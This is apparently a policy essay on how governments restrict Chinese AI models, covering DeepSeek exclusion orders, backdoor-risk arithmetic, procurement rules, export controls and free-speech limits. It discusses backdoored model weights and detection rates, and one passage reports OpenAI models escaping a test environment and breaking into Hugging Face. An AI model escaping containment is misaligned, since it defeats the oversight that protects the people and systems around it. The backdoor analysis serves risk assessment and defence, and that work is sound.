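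Supporters of the designation don't need to believe that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military can't plan properly if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over some lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but not obviously a reason to label the supplier a security risk. CCIA, a technology industry group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what conduct could earn them the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

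On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

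The government would have a stronger argument against a Chinese developer than it had against Anthropic, because it could point to a rival state with the power to give the developer orders. Its weakest claim, that the developer could interfere with a model after delivery, would still be weak, because Alibaba can't remotely access a downloaded copy of Qwen any more than Anthropic could access the Pentagon's copy of Claude. The black box argument doesn't help anyone choose between suppliers, because it applies equally to models from China, California or France.

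### What a test result changes

A prediction about a supplier and a test of its model can go into one calculation. The prediction provides a starting estimate of the chance that the model has a backdoor, and the test result raises or lowers that estimate.

Suppose officials guess that a model has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. They have to guess because nobody has any confirmed cases to count. Their test detects 60% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If they tested 10,000 such models, 500 would have backdoors and 9,500 would be clean. The test would catch 300 of the backdoors and miss 200. It would flag 475 of the clean models and pass the other 9,025.

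Of the 9,225 models that passed, 200 would have a backdoor, or about 2%. Of the 775 that set off an alarm, 300 would have one, or about 39%. The same calculation in probabilities is:

P(backdoor, given a clean result) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.022

P(backdoor, given an alarm) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.387

An alarm makes a backdoor nearly eight times as likely, but the alarm is still more likely to be false than true, so officials should investigate before they accuse anyone. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, a second alarm would raise the chance of a backdoor to about 88%. Two tests that look for the same sign would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second would add much less evidence.

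The starting estimate matters a great deal:

| Starting estimate | After a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 38.7% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 75% |

An official who starts with a 20% estimate that a model has a backdoor is more worried after a clean result than a colleague who starts at 5% was before the test. Even if they agree on how good the test is, they can reach different conclusions about the model because they disagree about how likely China is to plant a backdoor. Better tests would bring their conclusions closer together. Until then, officials should state their starting estimate and the reasons for it so that others can challenge it.

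### A payroll chatbot and a power-grid agent

Whether a 2% chance of a backdoor is acceptable depends on what the model can do. Suppose a furniture company uses a Chinese model in a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their pay. The chatbot can read payroll rules but can't move money. Suppose a power company uses the same model in an agent that can open and close switches on the grid. The table shows the chance of a backdoor multiplied by the loss it would cause. The dollar figures are invented and assume somebody would use any backdoor that exists.

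| | Payroll chatbot | Power-grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a backdoor | $200,000 | $500 million |
| Cost of a ban (replacing the model) | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Expected loss before testing | $10,000 | $25 million |
| Expected loss after a clean result | $4,300 | $10.8 million |
| Expected loss after an alarm | $77,400 | $194 million |

A ban starts to pay for itself when the chance of a backdoor reaches the cost of replacing the model divided by the possible loss. That threshold is 25% for the payroll chatbot and 0.4% for the power company's grid agent. Banning the chatbot would cost more than it saved unless the test flagged it, but the power company should replace its agent even after a clean result.

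A clean test result would lower the grid agent's risk from 5% to 0.4% only if the test caught about 93% of backdoors. Microsoft's scanner caught 88% of fixed-phrase backdoors, even under favourable conditions. So for now, no test could clear this agent, and officials would have to rely on their prediction about the supplier.

The replacement might have a backdoor too, since an outsider can poison an American model's training data. If the chance of that were 1%, switching would remove only about 1.2 percentage points of risk, worth $5.8 million, which is still more than the $2 million cost. Above about 1.8%, switching would cost more than it was worth. A government that assumes the domestic model is perfectly safe will overstate what a ban achieves.

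The power company could also reduce the possible loss. If the agent could only recommend actions and a human operator had to approve each one, a backdoor might do $20 million of damage instead of $500 million. The expected loss after a clean result would fall to about $430,000, and the company could reasonably keep the model. This depends on the operator checking the recommendations, and people often stop checking once a system has been right for months.

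These calculations cover one company at a time. If a hundred power companies ran the same weights, one trigger could disrupt all of them on the same day, leaving repair crews and spare equipment scarce. Each company would count only its own losses, so a government has reason to set a stricter standard than the companies would choose.

### How far precaution should go

Precaution makes most sense where tests are weak and removal is slow. Britain gave its carriers seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment, and a government that had waited for proof of sabotage would have started the removal later. Excluding a model before anyone depends on it is much cheaper than removing it later. This argument is weaker for most of the Chinese models DoorDash uses, because the company could replace them almost immediately. A government can wait for better evidence before restricting models like these.

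Critics object that a standard no foreign supplier could meet is really a rule about origin. If officials will reject a Chinese model even if it passes their tests, the tests serve no purpose and the developer has no reason to fix anything. A rule about origin can still be justified, as it probably is for an agent that controls a power grid. But officials should then defend it openly as a judgement about China. If they present it as a finding about the product, they invite other governments to exclude American models in the same way, as Kenya could with Claude.

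Secret evidence makes this dispute harder to settle. Governments have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing an intercepted message can expose a source. But outsiders can't tell a strong secret file from an empty one. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic shrank considerably once a judge could read the record. In the China Telecom and TikTok cases, the judges decided without relying on classified material. When a court does need it, Britain sometimes appoints special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party.

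Published weights offer a way around this problem. If an intelligence agency learned of a backdoor in Qwen, it could publish the trigger without revealing how it found out, and anyone with the same weights could check. Criminals could use the trigger too, so the agency would first have to warn important users and give them time to switch. It might also prefer to keep quiet and watch who uses the backdoor. Still, outsiders could never have checked claims about Kaspersky's contacts with Russian intelligence this way, and officials who claim to know of a specific backdoor in a model should have to explain why they haven't published the trigger.

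A reasonable policy would require more evidence as the possible harm falls and the reach of the restriction grows. For a model that controls a power grid or handles military plans, the supplier's legal position could be enough to justify a restriction. For ordinary office work in government, officials could require a demonstrated weakness that the supplier won't fix. They should have evidence of wrongdoing, or a warning that independent testers have confirmed, before barring private companies from running downloaded weights for jobs like payroll.

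A precautionary ban should also be easy to revise. In Kaspersky's case, the D.C. Circuit listed features that make a restriction less burdensome, including an expiry date, conditions instead of an absolute bar, and a way for the company to end the restriction by correcting the problem. Congress included none of these in the Kaspersky law, and the court still upheld it. These features would be more useful for AI models, because detection methods are improving quickly and a model that nobody can clear today might be testable in two years.

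## Barring a model from government systems

A government can stop its own staff from using a model much more easily than it can stop everyone else, because it owns the computers and signs the contracts. Most official measures against DeepSeek have therefore begun with government devices. In the United States, the main tool is now an exclusion and removal order, which bars a supplier from federal purchases and requires its products to be removed from federal systems.

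### How an exclusion and removal order works

Congress banned Kaspersky and Huawei from federal systems by naming them in statutes. In December 2018 it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets officials exclude a supplier without a new law each time. The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency refers a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council once it has a "reasonable basis" to conclude that there is a substantial supply chain risk. Companies and individuals can also send in information, according to McCarter & English (2024).
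2. The council reviews public and non-public information. Under Title 41 of the U.S. Code, a senior official from the White House budget office chairs it. Other members come from the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, among others.
3. If the council recommends an order, it notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object. The council may describe changes that could lead it to withdraw the recommendation, but the statute, reprinted in PocketLaw's *Section 1323 Functions and authorities*, leaves this entirely to the council.
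4. One of three officials then decides. As Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains, Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.
5. The deciding official notifies Congress, and agencies must comply. An order can let them apply for exceptions.
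6. The supplier has 60 days to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear the case, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Jumping Exclusions* (2019).

The council can withhold information for national security reasons, so the supplier may have to argue without knowing the whole case against it. The regulations, reprinted by FindLaw, also limit the court to a fixed list of documents. But according to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §1323*, officials can't issue an order just because a supplier is foreign-owned, so they need some further reason to expect harm.

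FASCSA also lets the head of a single agency act without the council, but only on that agency's own purchases. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency can delay the notice in an urgent case. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision on a broad reading of the act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That reading would probably help the government if DeepSeek sued.

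The first public order that went through the council named Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. It took effect on 11 July 2025, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not publish it until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). It covers intelligence agencies and systems that hold certain tightly controlled intelligence, and has no end date. The public entry, quoted in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, refers to information sent to Acronis in its notice but gives no reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

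### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave at least some reasons for excluding DeepSeek. The printed copy of Order 2026-01 is dated 24 July 2026, but *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives the date as 26 June. The department published the order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) has the fullest account of the order's terms. The order binds federal civilian agencies but exempts their national security systems. Agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through online marketplaces and approved-product lists. They must also immediately remove DeepSeek products, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek an exception.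 The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

An agency that wanted to keep a product had to apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issue. It needed a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and had to describe any other safeguards it could use. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, decides on these requests. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article from an AI-run news site, calculates that the window, counted from 24 July, closed on 22 September, four weeks before the order was public. Agencies presumably received their copies in July, but a company that had sold them software built on DeepSeek might not have known that its customers needed to apply.

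The order may also hinder testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so it would seem to need an exception to keep DeepSeek's next model on its own computers, even if only to look for flaws.

### Whether the evidence covers local weights

Mullin described several risks, most of which depend on a connection to DeepSeek:

| Risk stated in the order | DeepSeek's own app or interface | Weights on an agency's server |
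|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state can demand data | Applies | Does not apply, because DeepSeek receives nothing |
| Creating an account reveals personal details and may let DeepSeek track the user | Applies | Does not apply, because there is no account |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Does not apply unless other software sends the data |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
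| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies |

Only the last risk remains when an agency runs the weights on an isolated server. Mullin wrote that the models "may" contain malware, and The Stochastic Parrot found that the only research cited for this was NowSecure's study of the iPhone app. That study did not examine the weights, and NowSecure said that organisations could still run the model.

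The order also cites DeepSeek's privacy policy and a House select committee report. The report says that the DeepSeek app sends Americans' data through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the US government lists as a Chinese military company. That is a good reason to keep the app off officials' phones, but it doesn't apply to a copy of the weights that never contacts DeepSeek. The report also says that DeepSeek collects users' typing patterns, though the company later told South Korean inspectors that it never had.

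Better evidence about the models themselves was available, such as CrowdStrike's results on insecure code and CAISI's on agent hijacking. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order cites neither of the two DeepSeek evaluations by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. This evidence would support a ban on using DeepSeek for coding or as an agent, but the same limits should then apply to any American model that did equally badly.

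Mullin also relied on the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence" that the department has not published, so the full case may be stronger. The published evidence amply supports removing DeepSeek's app and hosted service, but gives little support for removing weights that an agency runs on its own closed network. A government could still justify removing the weights by predicting that China might order DeepSeek to hide something in a future model, but officials should state that prediction openly rather than rely on flaws in the iPhone app.

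### What counts as a derivative in law

It isn't entirely clear that the order covers local weights. The Stochastic Parrot found that the six-page order never uses the word "weights" or defines "implementations". DeepSeek's published models are probably "products" in the ordinary sense, even though the company gives them away. The regulations also define a "source" as a supplier "at any tier", according to eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations. If an American company sells an agency a product built on R1, DeepSeek is arguably a supplier one tier down, even without a contract with either of them.

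The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is harder to apply, because programmers usually use "implementation" to mean code that carries out some method. An agency could read the phrase in at least three ways, which give different answers for different products:

| Product | Covered if it must contain DeepSeek's weights, altered or not? | Covered if training on DeepSeek's answers also counts? | Covered if any use of DeepSeek's tools or code also counts? |
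|---|---|---|---|
| R1 on an American company's cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity's R1 1776, a further-trained version of R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An American company's model trained on R1's answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A payroll program partly written by DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |

The widest reading has some basis, because if R1 left a security hole in the payroll program, the hole would remain after the agency deleted R1. But a programmer can copy code from a chatbot without leaving any record, and a careful review could find the hole whoever wrote the code. This reading could also cover models whose developers took nothing from DeepSeek except its published training code.

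Training on a model's answers is a harder case, because it can pass on some of the model's faults and not others, as DeepSeek's own distilled models showed. People have also posted a lot of text from DeepSeek's models on the web, so most new models have probably trained on some of it by accident. A rule that barred any model trained on such text would exclude nearly every recent model, including American ones.

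A workable definition could cover any model that contains DeepSeek's weights, however much someone has altered them, and any model whose maker deliberately trained it on a substantial set of DeepSeek's answers. Sellers would have to disclose either kind. The rule would still depend partly on sellers' honesty, and *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that third-party products are difficult to track. Technical tests can help identify altered weights but are less reliable for models trained only on DeepSeek's answers.

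### What Congress has passed and what it has not

Some restrictions aimed at DeepSeek by name are already law. In December 2025 Congress acted against the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Bot Mutiny. The annual defence act signed that month also required the Pentagon to keep AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, off its systems. Order 2026-01 covered the ordinary systems of civilian agencies, which these measures had left out.

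The other main proposals are still bills. They differ in how they describe what they would ban:

- The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act dates from February 2025. Its Senate counterpart, S. 765, defines its target as the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, as Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* shows. A copy of R1 on an agency's own server doesn't fit easily within that definition.
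- The No Adversarial AI Act would ban AI models from all foreign adversaries, not just DeepSeek, from federal systems. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, was still describing what it would do "if passed" on 19 October 2026, in Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have the council keep a public list of such AI.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 lists developers by name and defines derivative models. The House has its own proposal, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670).

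An agency with a list of banned developers knows exactly whom to avoid, but the list becomes outdated when a new company appears or a listed one changes its name. A rule based on country automatically covers new companies, but it treats careful and careless developers the same. Either approach needs a definition of derivatives, or an American company could rename a banned model and sell it to the government.

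The defence bill has the best chance, since Congress passes one every year, but the two houses can change or drop a section in the Senate's version when they agree on a final text. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### How states and other countries drew the line

Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on state devices within weeks of its app becoming popular. Virginia's order of 11 February 2025 covers state devices and networks. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*, the order cited the app's unencrypted traffic, the model's weakness against jailbreaks and its failure to block harmful prompts. The last two problems can remain in downloaded weights. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would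 also have covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Officials often wrote the early bans quickly, with phone apps and websites in mind. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* quotes an email telling US Commerce Department staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek". The Dutch government stopped civil servants from using the app under a policy on countries with offensive hacking programmes, according to Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* describes the measures in Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as limits on the app.

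| Government | DeepSeek's app or website | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies (2026) | Banned | Probably banned, though the order never mentions weights |
| Virginia | Banned on state devices and networks | Probably banned there too, since the order covers downloading or using DeepSeek's AI |
| New York | Downloads banned on state devices | Unclear |
| South Korea | Restricted on government computers | Unclear; the stated concerns were data collection and leaks |
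| Taiwan | Banned in government | Unclear; the main stated concern was data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia | Banned on government systems and devices | Possibly banned, since the direction covers "products" as well as apps and web services |
| Czech Republic | Banned in state administration | Exempt from the cyber agency's warning under certain conditions |

The Czech approach fits the evidence best. In July 2025 the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, warned against DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces, and the government barred DeepSeek's products from the state administration. The warning exempted open-source models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, if their code is open to inspection. The exemption lets agencies keep using a free model without sending data to DeepSeek, but it doesn't protect them against a backdoor in the weights, which nobody can read the way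 they can read code. A Czech ministry that wanted to connect such a model to its email or payment systems would therefore need stricter rules than the warning provides.

### Why governments start with themselves

Government offices hold tax returns, medical records and military plans, which staff can disclose by accident. Budd (2025), a US senator, wrote to the Pentagon in February that its employees had connected to Chinese servers by using DeepSeek on work devices. A ban on the hosted service can stop such connections immediately, whatever DeepSeek's intentions.

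The government also has clearer authority over its own systems. The D.C. Circuit stressed in upholding the Kaspersky law that the government had only stopped its own use of the software. An agency that chooses another model for its staff doesn't take a product away from private users or stop anyone from reading opinions that Beijing dislikes.

A government ban can also be cheap, in which case less evidence is needed to justify it. In the earlier payroll example, replacing the model cost $50,000, and a ban paid for itself only if the chance of a backdoor was at least 25%. If an agency already subscribes to another model and can switch for $2,000, the threshold falls to 1%. For most office work, an American agency can probably find a replacement at a modest price.

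A ban may cause much bigger problems elsewhere. For a ministry in Nairobi that wants to keep citizens' records on its own servers, the best model it can afford to run may be Chinese. If it switched to an American hosted service, it would be sending those records to a foreign company.

### How a ban on government use reaches contractors

American agencies do much of their work through private companies, so a ban that covered only the agencies' own computers would leave large gaps. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchases, closes many of them with clause 52.204-30. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a contractor under this clause may not supply a product banned by an applicable FASCSA order or use one in performing the contract. The contractor must also keep checking SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders and include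 the clause in its subcontracts. Contracting officers have to add the clause when they extend an older contract, so it comes to cover more contracts even if an agency buys nothing new.

Virginia's order is narrower, since it stops contractors from using DeepSeek only on equipment the state owns or leases. A consultant working for Virginia could apparently still use R1 on a private laptop. The federal clause would apply based on what the consultant used R1 for, regardless of who owned the laptop.

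The rules don't settle what counts as "use" under the federal clause, so contractors have to guess, according to the National Law Review. Suppose the furniture shop wins a contract to supply desks to the Department of Agriculture, and its customer service assistant runs on DeepSeek. If the assistant answers the department's question about a late delivery, the shop may well be using DeepSeek to perform the contract. If it only answers questions from the public, the shop has a good argument that it isn't using DeepSeek for the contract, but it would have to keep the two kinds of work separate and be able to prove it.

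Agencies can also write AI requirements into their contracts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, issued an AI purchasing policy in October 2026 that contracting officers could use immediately, before the formal rulemaking.

Contractors have reason to be cautious even before the rules are clear. After the government moved against Anthropic, Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised them to assess their use of Anthropic's technology immediately. A company that sells to both agencies and the public may find it cheaper to drop DeepSeek altogether than to maintain two versions of its software. The order would then reduce private use, even though FASCSA gives Homeland Security no power to ban it.

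## Restricting use by companies and individuals

An exclusion order affects a private company only through its government work. A furniture shop that sells only to the public can ignore the order against DeepSeek and keep using its Chinese model. To change what that shop does, a government could warn it, require it to disclose which model it uses, hold someone liable for the model, or forbid the shop to use it. Each step needs firmer legal authority than the one before.

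The American government has discussed nearly all of these measures and adopted very few. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025: a public advisory, an executive order on companies that host Chinese models, Entity List designations for several Chinese developers, and draft Commerce Department rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. The article relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department commented.

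In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models, but the framework does not restrict open models after their release. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Public warnings

A public warning is not legally binding, and an agency can generally publish one without new powers. It can still have a large effect. For example, a bank's lawyers would find it hard to approve a model that the National Security Agency had warned against.

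How much a warning matters to users depends on what the warning is about. The September 2026 advisory on distillation, covered in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), may embarrass a company that uses Kimi, but it gives the furniture shop no reason to think its customers' addresses are in danger.

One of Axios' sources described a campaign to draw attention to possible backdoors in Chinese models instead of banning them. Since nobody has publicly documented such a backdoor, agencies that emphasised this risk could lose credibility they might need later. They would do better to publish specific test results, such as how often a model writes insecure code. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security favour publishing findings about security risks, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers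 Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

### Disclosure of use

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese AI models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan would "name and shame" companies to discourage use, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

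The legal basis is also unclear. The Securities and Exchange Commission can make listed companies such as Airbnb disclose facts that matter to investors, but a private start-up has no such duty. A disclosure rule that covers every company would probably need an act of Congress.

The wording of the notice could matter in court. American courts usually let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their products. But in 2015 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of a rule that made companies say certain products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that fund war in the Congo. The judges objected that the phrase made companies condemn themselves. A notice saying "this assistant uses Qwen" would be much closer to a plain fact than one saying "this assistant uses an adversary's technology".

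A notice that named only the model would leave out who runs it and where, which is the information customers need most. A company that sent its customers' messages to Alibaba's servers could post the same notice as Airbnb, which uses only American providers to run its Chinese models. A better rule would require companies to disclose the operator and location too.

Companies can also disclose only what they know, and a shop that buys a chatbot may not know which model it was built on. The government has had this problem too. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

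### Liability for companies that host a model

The executive order considered in 2025 would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. A president can't create a new right to sue by executive order alone, so the plan would have needed authority from a statute, perhaps the emergency powers law discussed below.

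Making cloud companies liable for failures of the models they host would give them a reason to test those models, and a company such as Microsoft can do this far more thoroughly than a furniture shop can. But no host can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Suppose a host earns $1 million a year from a model and would owe $500 million after a serious breach. It should stop offering the model if it thinks the yearly chance of a breach is above 0.2%, and current tests can't show that the chance is lower.

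The order could therefore have effectively banned hosting. The hosts' customers might then have turned to the Chinese developer's own interface, which would send their data to China. A narrower rule could make hosts liable only if they failed to take reasonable precautions, such as isolating the model and scanning its files. Lawyers would still argue over whether the model caused a particular breach, since every model sometimes writes insecure code.

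### Conditions on critical infrastructure

In power grids, pipelines and water systems, a government can restrict some uses of a model without restricting others. A regulator could let a power company use Qwen to answer payroll questions, require a human to approve anything the model recommends for the grid, and forbid the model from controlling switches. These limits match the harm each use could cause fairly closely.

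In the United States, federal authority to set such rules varies by industry. Federal regulators already approve binding security standards for the main electricity grid, including one on suppliers, and the Transportation Security Administration issues security directives to pipelines. Federal oversight of water systems is much weaker. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. A small water company with one technician would therefore be harder to regulate than a large power company, even though it may be easier to attack.

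### What an Entity listing does to a download

The Entity List restricts what Americans and others may send to a listed organisation. When the furniture shop downloads a model's published weights, it receives a file and sends the developer nothing that needs a licence. Axios therefore overstates the effect on published weights when it writes that adding Chinese developers to the list would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

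Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but the listing did not stop Hugging Face from using Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model to analyse an attack in July 2026. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

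Without a licence, Americans may not sell chips to a listed developer or send it controlled software or unpublished technical information. Customers of the developer's hosted service could break this rule by accident. A question about a late delivery would be harmless, but an engineer who pasted unpublished design drawings into Zhipu's own chatbot might be exporting technology to a listed company.

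Some companies would stop using a listed developer's models even where the legal rule allowed it, because their lawyers or banks dislike the association. The effect could therefore be much wider than the rule, though hard to predict.

Listings may become more useful against distillation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated giving someone access to an AI model as an export, which Mayer Brown (2026) calls novel. If courts accept that view, an American company would need a licence to let a listed developer use its models. Khawam argues that export controls can still work through chokepoints of this kind after developers publish weights. However, Moonshot allegedly got access through false accounts, which a listing alone would not expose.

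Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that steal American technology through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that a bill drafted by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify such companies and consider both penalties. Some listings seemed certain to Uren in July, but the administration has held back, partly for diplomatic reasons.

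### An ICTS prohibition or a criminal ban

The Commerce Department's ICTS powers are much broader. They come from a 2019 executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law that lets presidents restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The department can restrict buying, importing, installing or using technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if it finds an unacceptable risk. It can act against one supplier, as it did with Kaspersky, or write a rule for a whole class of products.

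The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on internet-connected cars is the closest precedent for a rule on Chinese AI. It phases out new cars that contain certain Chinese or Russian software, regardless of which company wrote it. But it exempts most open-source software, which it defines as software whose human-readable source code is fully available. Published weights would not fit that exemption, since nobody can read them as source code. Regulators writing a rule on AI models would therefore have to decide how to treat weights that anyone can download for free.

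The department would also have to show that a foreigner has some interest in the property involved. That is easy with a paid subscription but less clear with a file that DeepSeek has given away under a licence that allows almost any use. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit overturned Treasury sanctions on parts of Tornado Cash, a program for hiding cryptocurrency payments, because no one could own or control the unchangeable code. Chinese developers keep some legal rights in most of the models they publish, so the cases differ, but a company fighting a ban on weights would cite the ruling.

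Wilfully violating an ICTS prohibition is already a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can be more lenient, and in the Kaspersky case it did not penalise people who simply kept using the software they already had.

Congress could also pass its own criminal ban. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology developed in China, with similar prison terms, but the bill has not become law. Under the bill, a student who downloaded Qwen for homework could in principle have faced prosecution. So could a programmer who downloaded an American company's model without knowing it was derived from Kimi, unless prosecutors had to prove knowledge. Prosecutors and juries would probably resist such cases, and people would then learn that they could ignore the law.

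This table compares what the three measures would mean for an American company:

| Activity | Entity listing | ICTS prohibition | Hawley's proposed import ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download published weights | Allowed | Commerce could try to forbid it | Forbidden |
| Run a copy downloaded earlier | Allowed | Commerce could try to forbid it | Unclear, because the ban concerns imports |
| Pay for the developer's hosted service | Allowed if no controlled technology goes to the developer | Commerce could forbid it | Probably forbidden |
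| Sell the developer advanced chips | Needs a licence | Outside the main purpose of these powers | Forbidden under a separate part of the bill |

### The exemption for informational materials

The emergency powers law has an exception that could defeat an ICTS ban on weights. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the law to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as books and films. In 1994 it extended this protection to any format or medium and added examples such as compact disks.

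TikTok and its users relied on the exception in 2020, after President Trump used the emergency powers law to order a ban on the app. On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington stopped the government from removing TikTok from app stores, hours before the removal was due. A month later Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the remaining restrictions in a case brought by three people who made videos for the app. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not the videos. The judges answered that cutting off those services would regulate the videos indirectly. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, before an appeals court decided the question.

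The 2024 law that forced TikTok's sale avoided the problem because Congress passed it as a separate statute. Congress can pass a similar statute for AI models, but the Commerce Department can't avoid the problem on its own.

No court has decided whether weights are informational materials. Like weights, a compact disk is useless without a machine to read it, and Congress put disks on the list. A developer that publishes weights is distributing a finished file, much as a publisher distributes a recording. But a recording always plays the same song, whereas a model can write software, run a customer service desk or attack a network. It does work for its user, as antivirus software does. When Commerce banned Kaspersky's antivirus software, it still allowed purely informational services, such as the company's reports on cyber threats.

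The exception might protect weights better than a hosted service. The Treasury's sanctions rules have long limited it to works that already exist at the time of the transaction. Published weights already exist, but a hosted model generates each answer on request. If courts followed this approach, Commerce could ban DeepSeek's app more easily than its weights, which would fit the evidence on data risks fairly well.

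### The right to receive foreign speech

Even an act of Congress must satisfy the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that had the post office hold foreign mail it judged to be "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American publisher, sued after the post office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Court ruled against the law because many people would be afraid to ask the government for propaganda.

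The case protected the rights of American readers, not foreign publishers. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so DeepSeek probably couldn't bring a similar claim from China, but a researcher in Ohio who wants to study its model could. The case also shows that a restriction can be unconstitutional even if it falls short of a ban, as the 1962 law did. A rule requiring people to register with the government before downloading a Chinese model might be similar enough to face the same objection.

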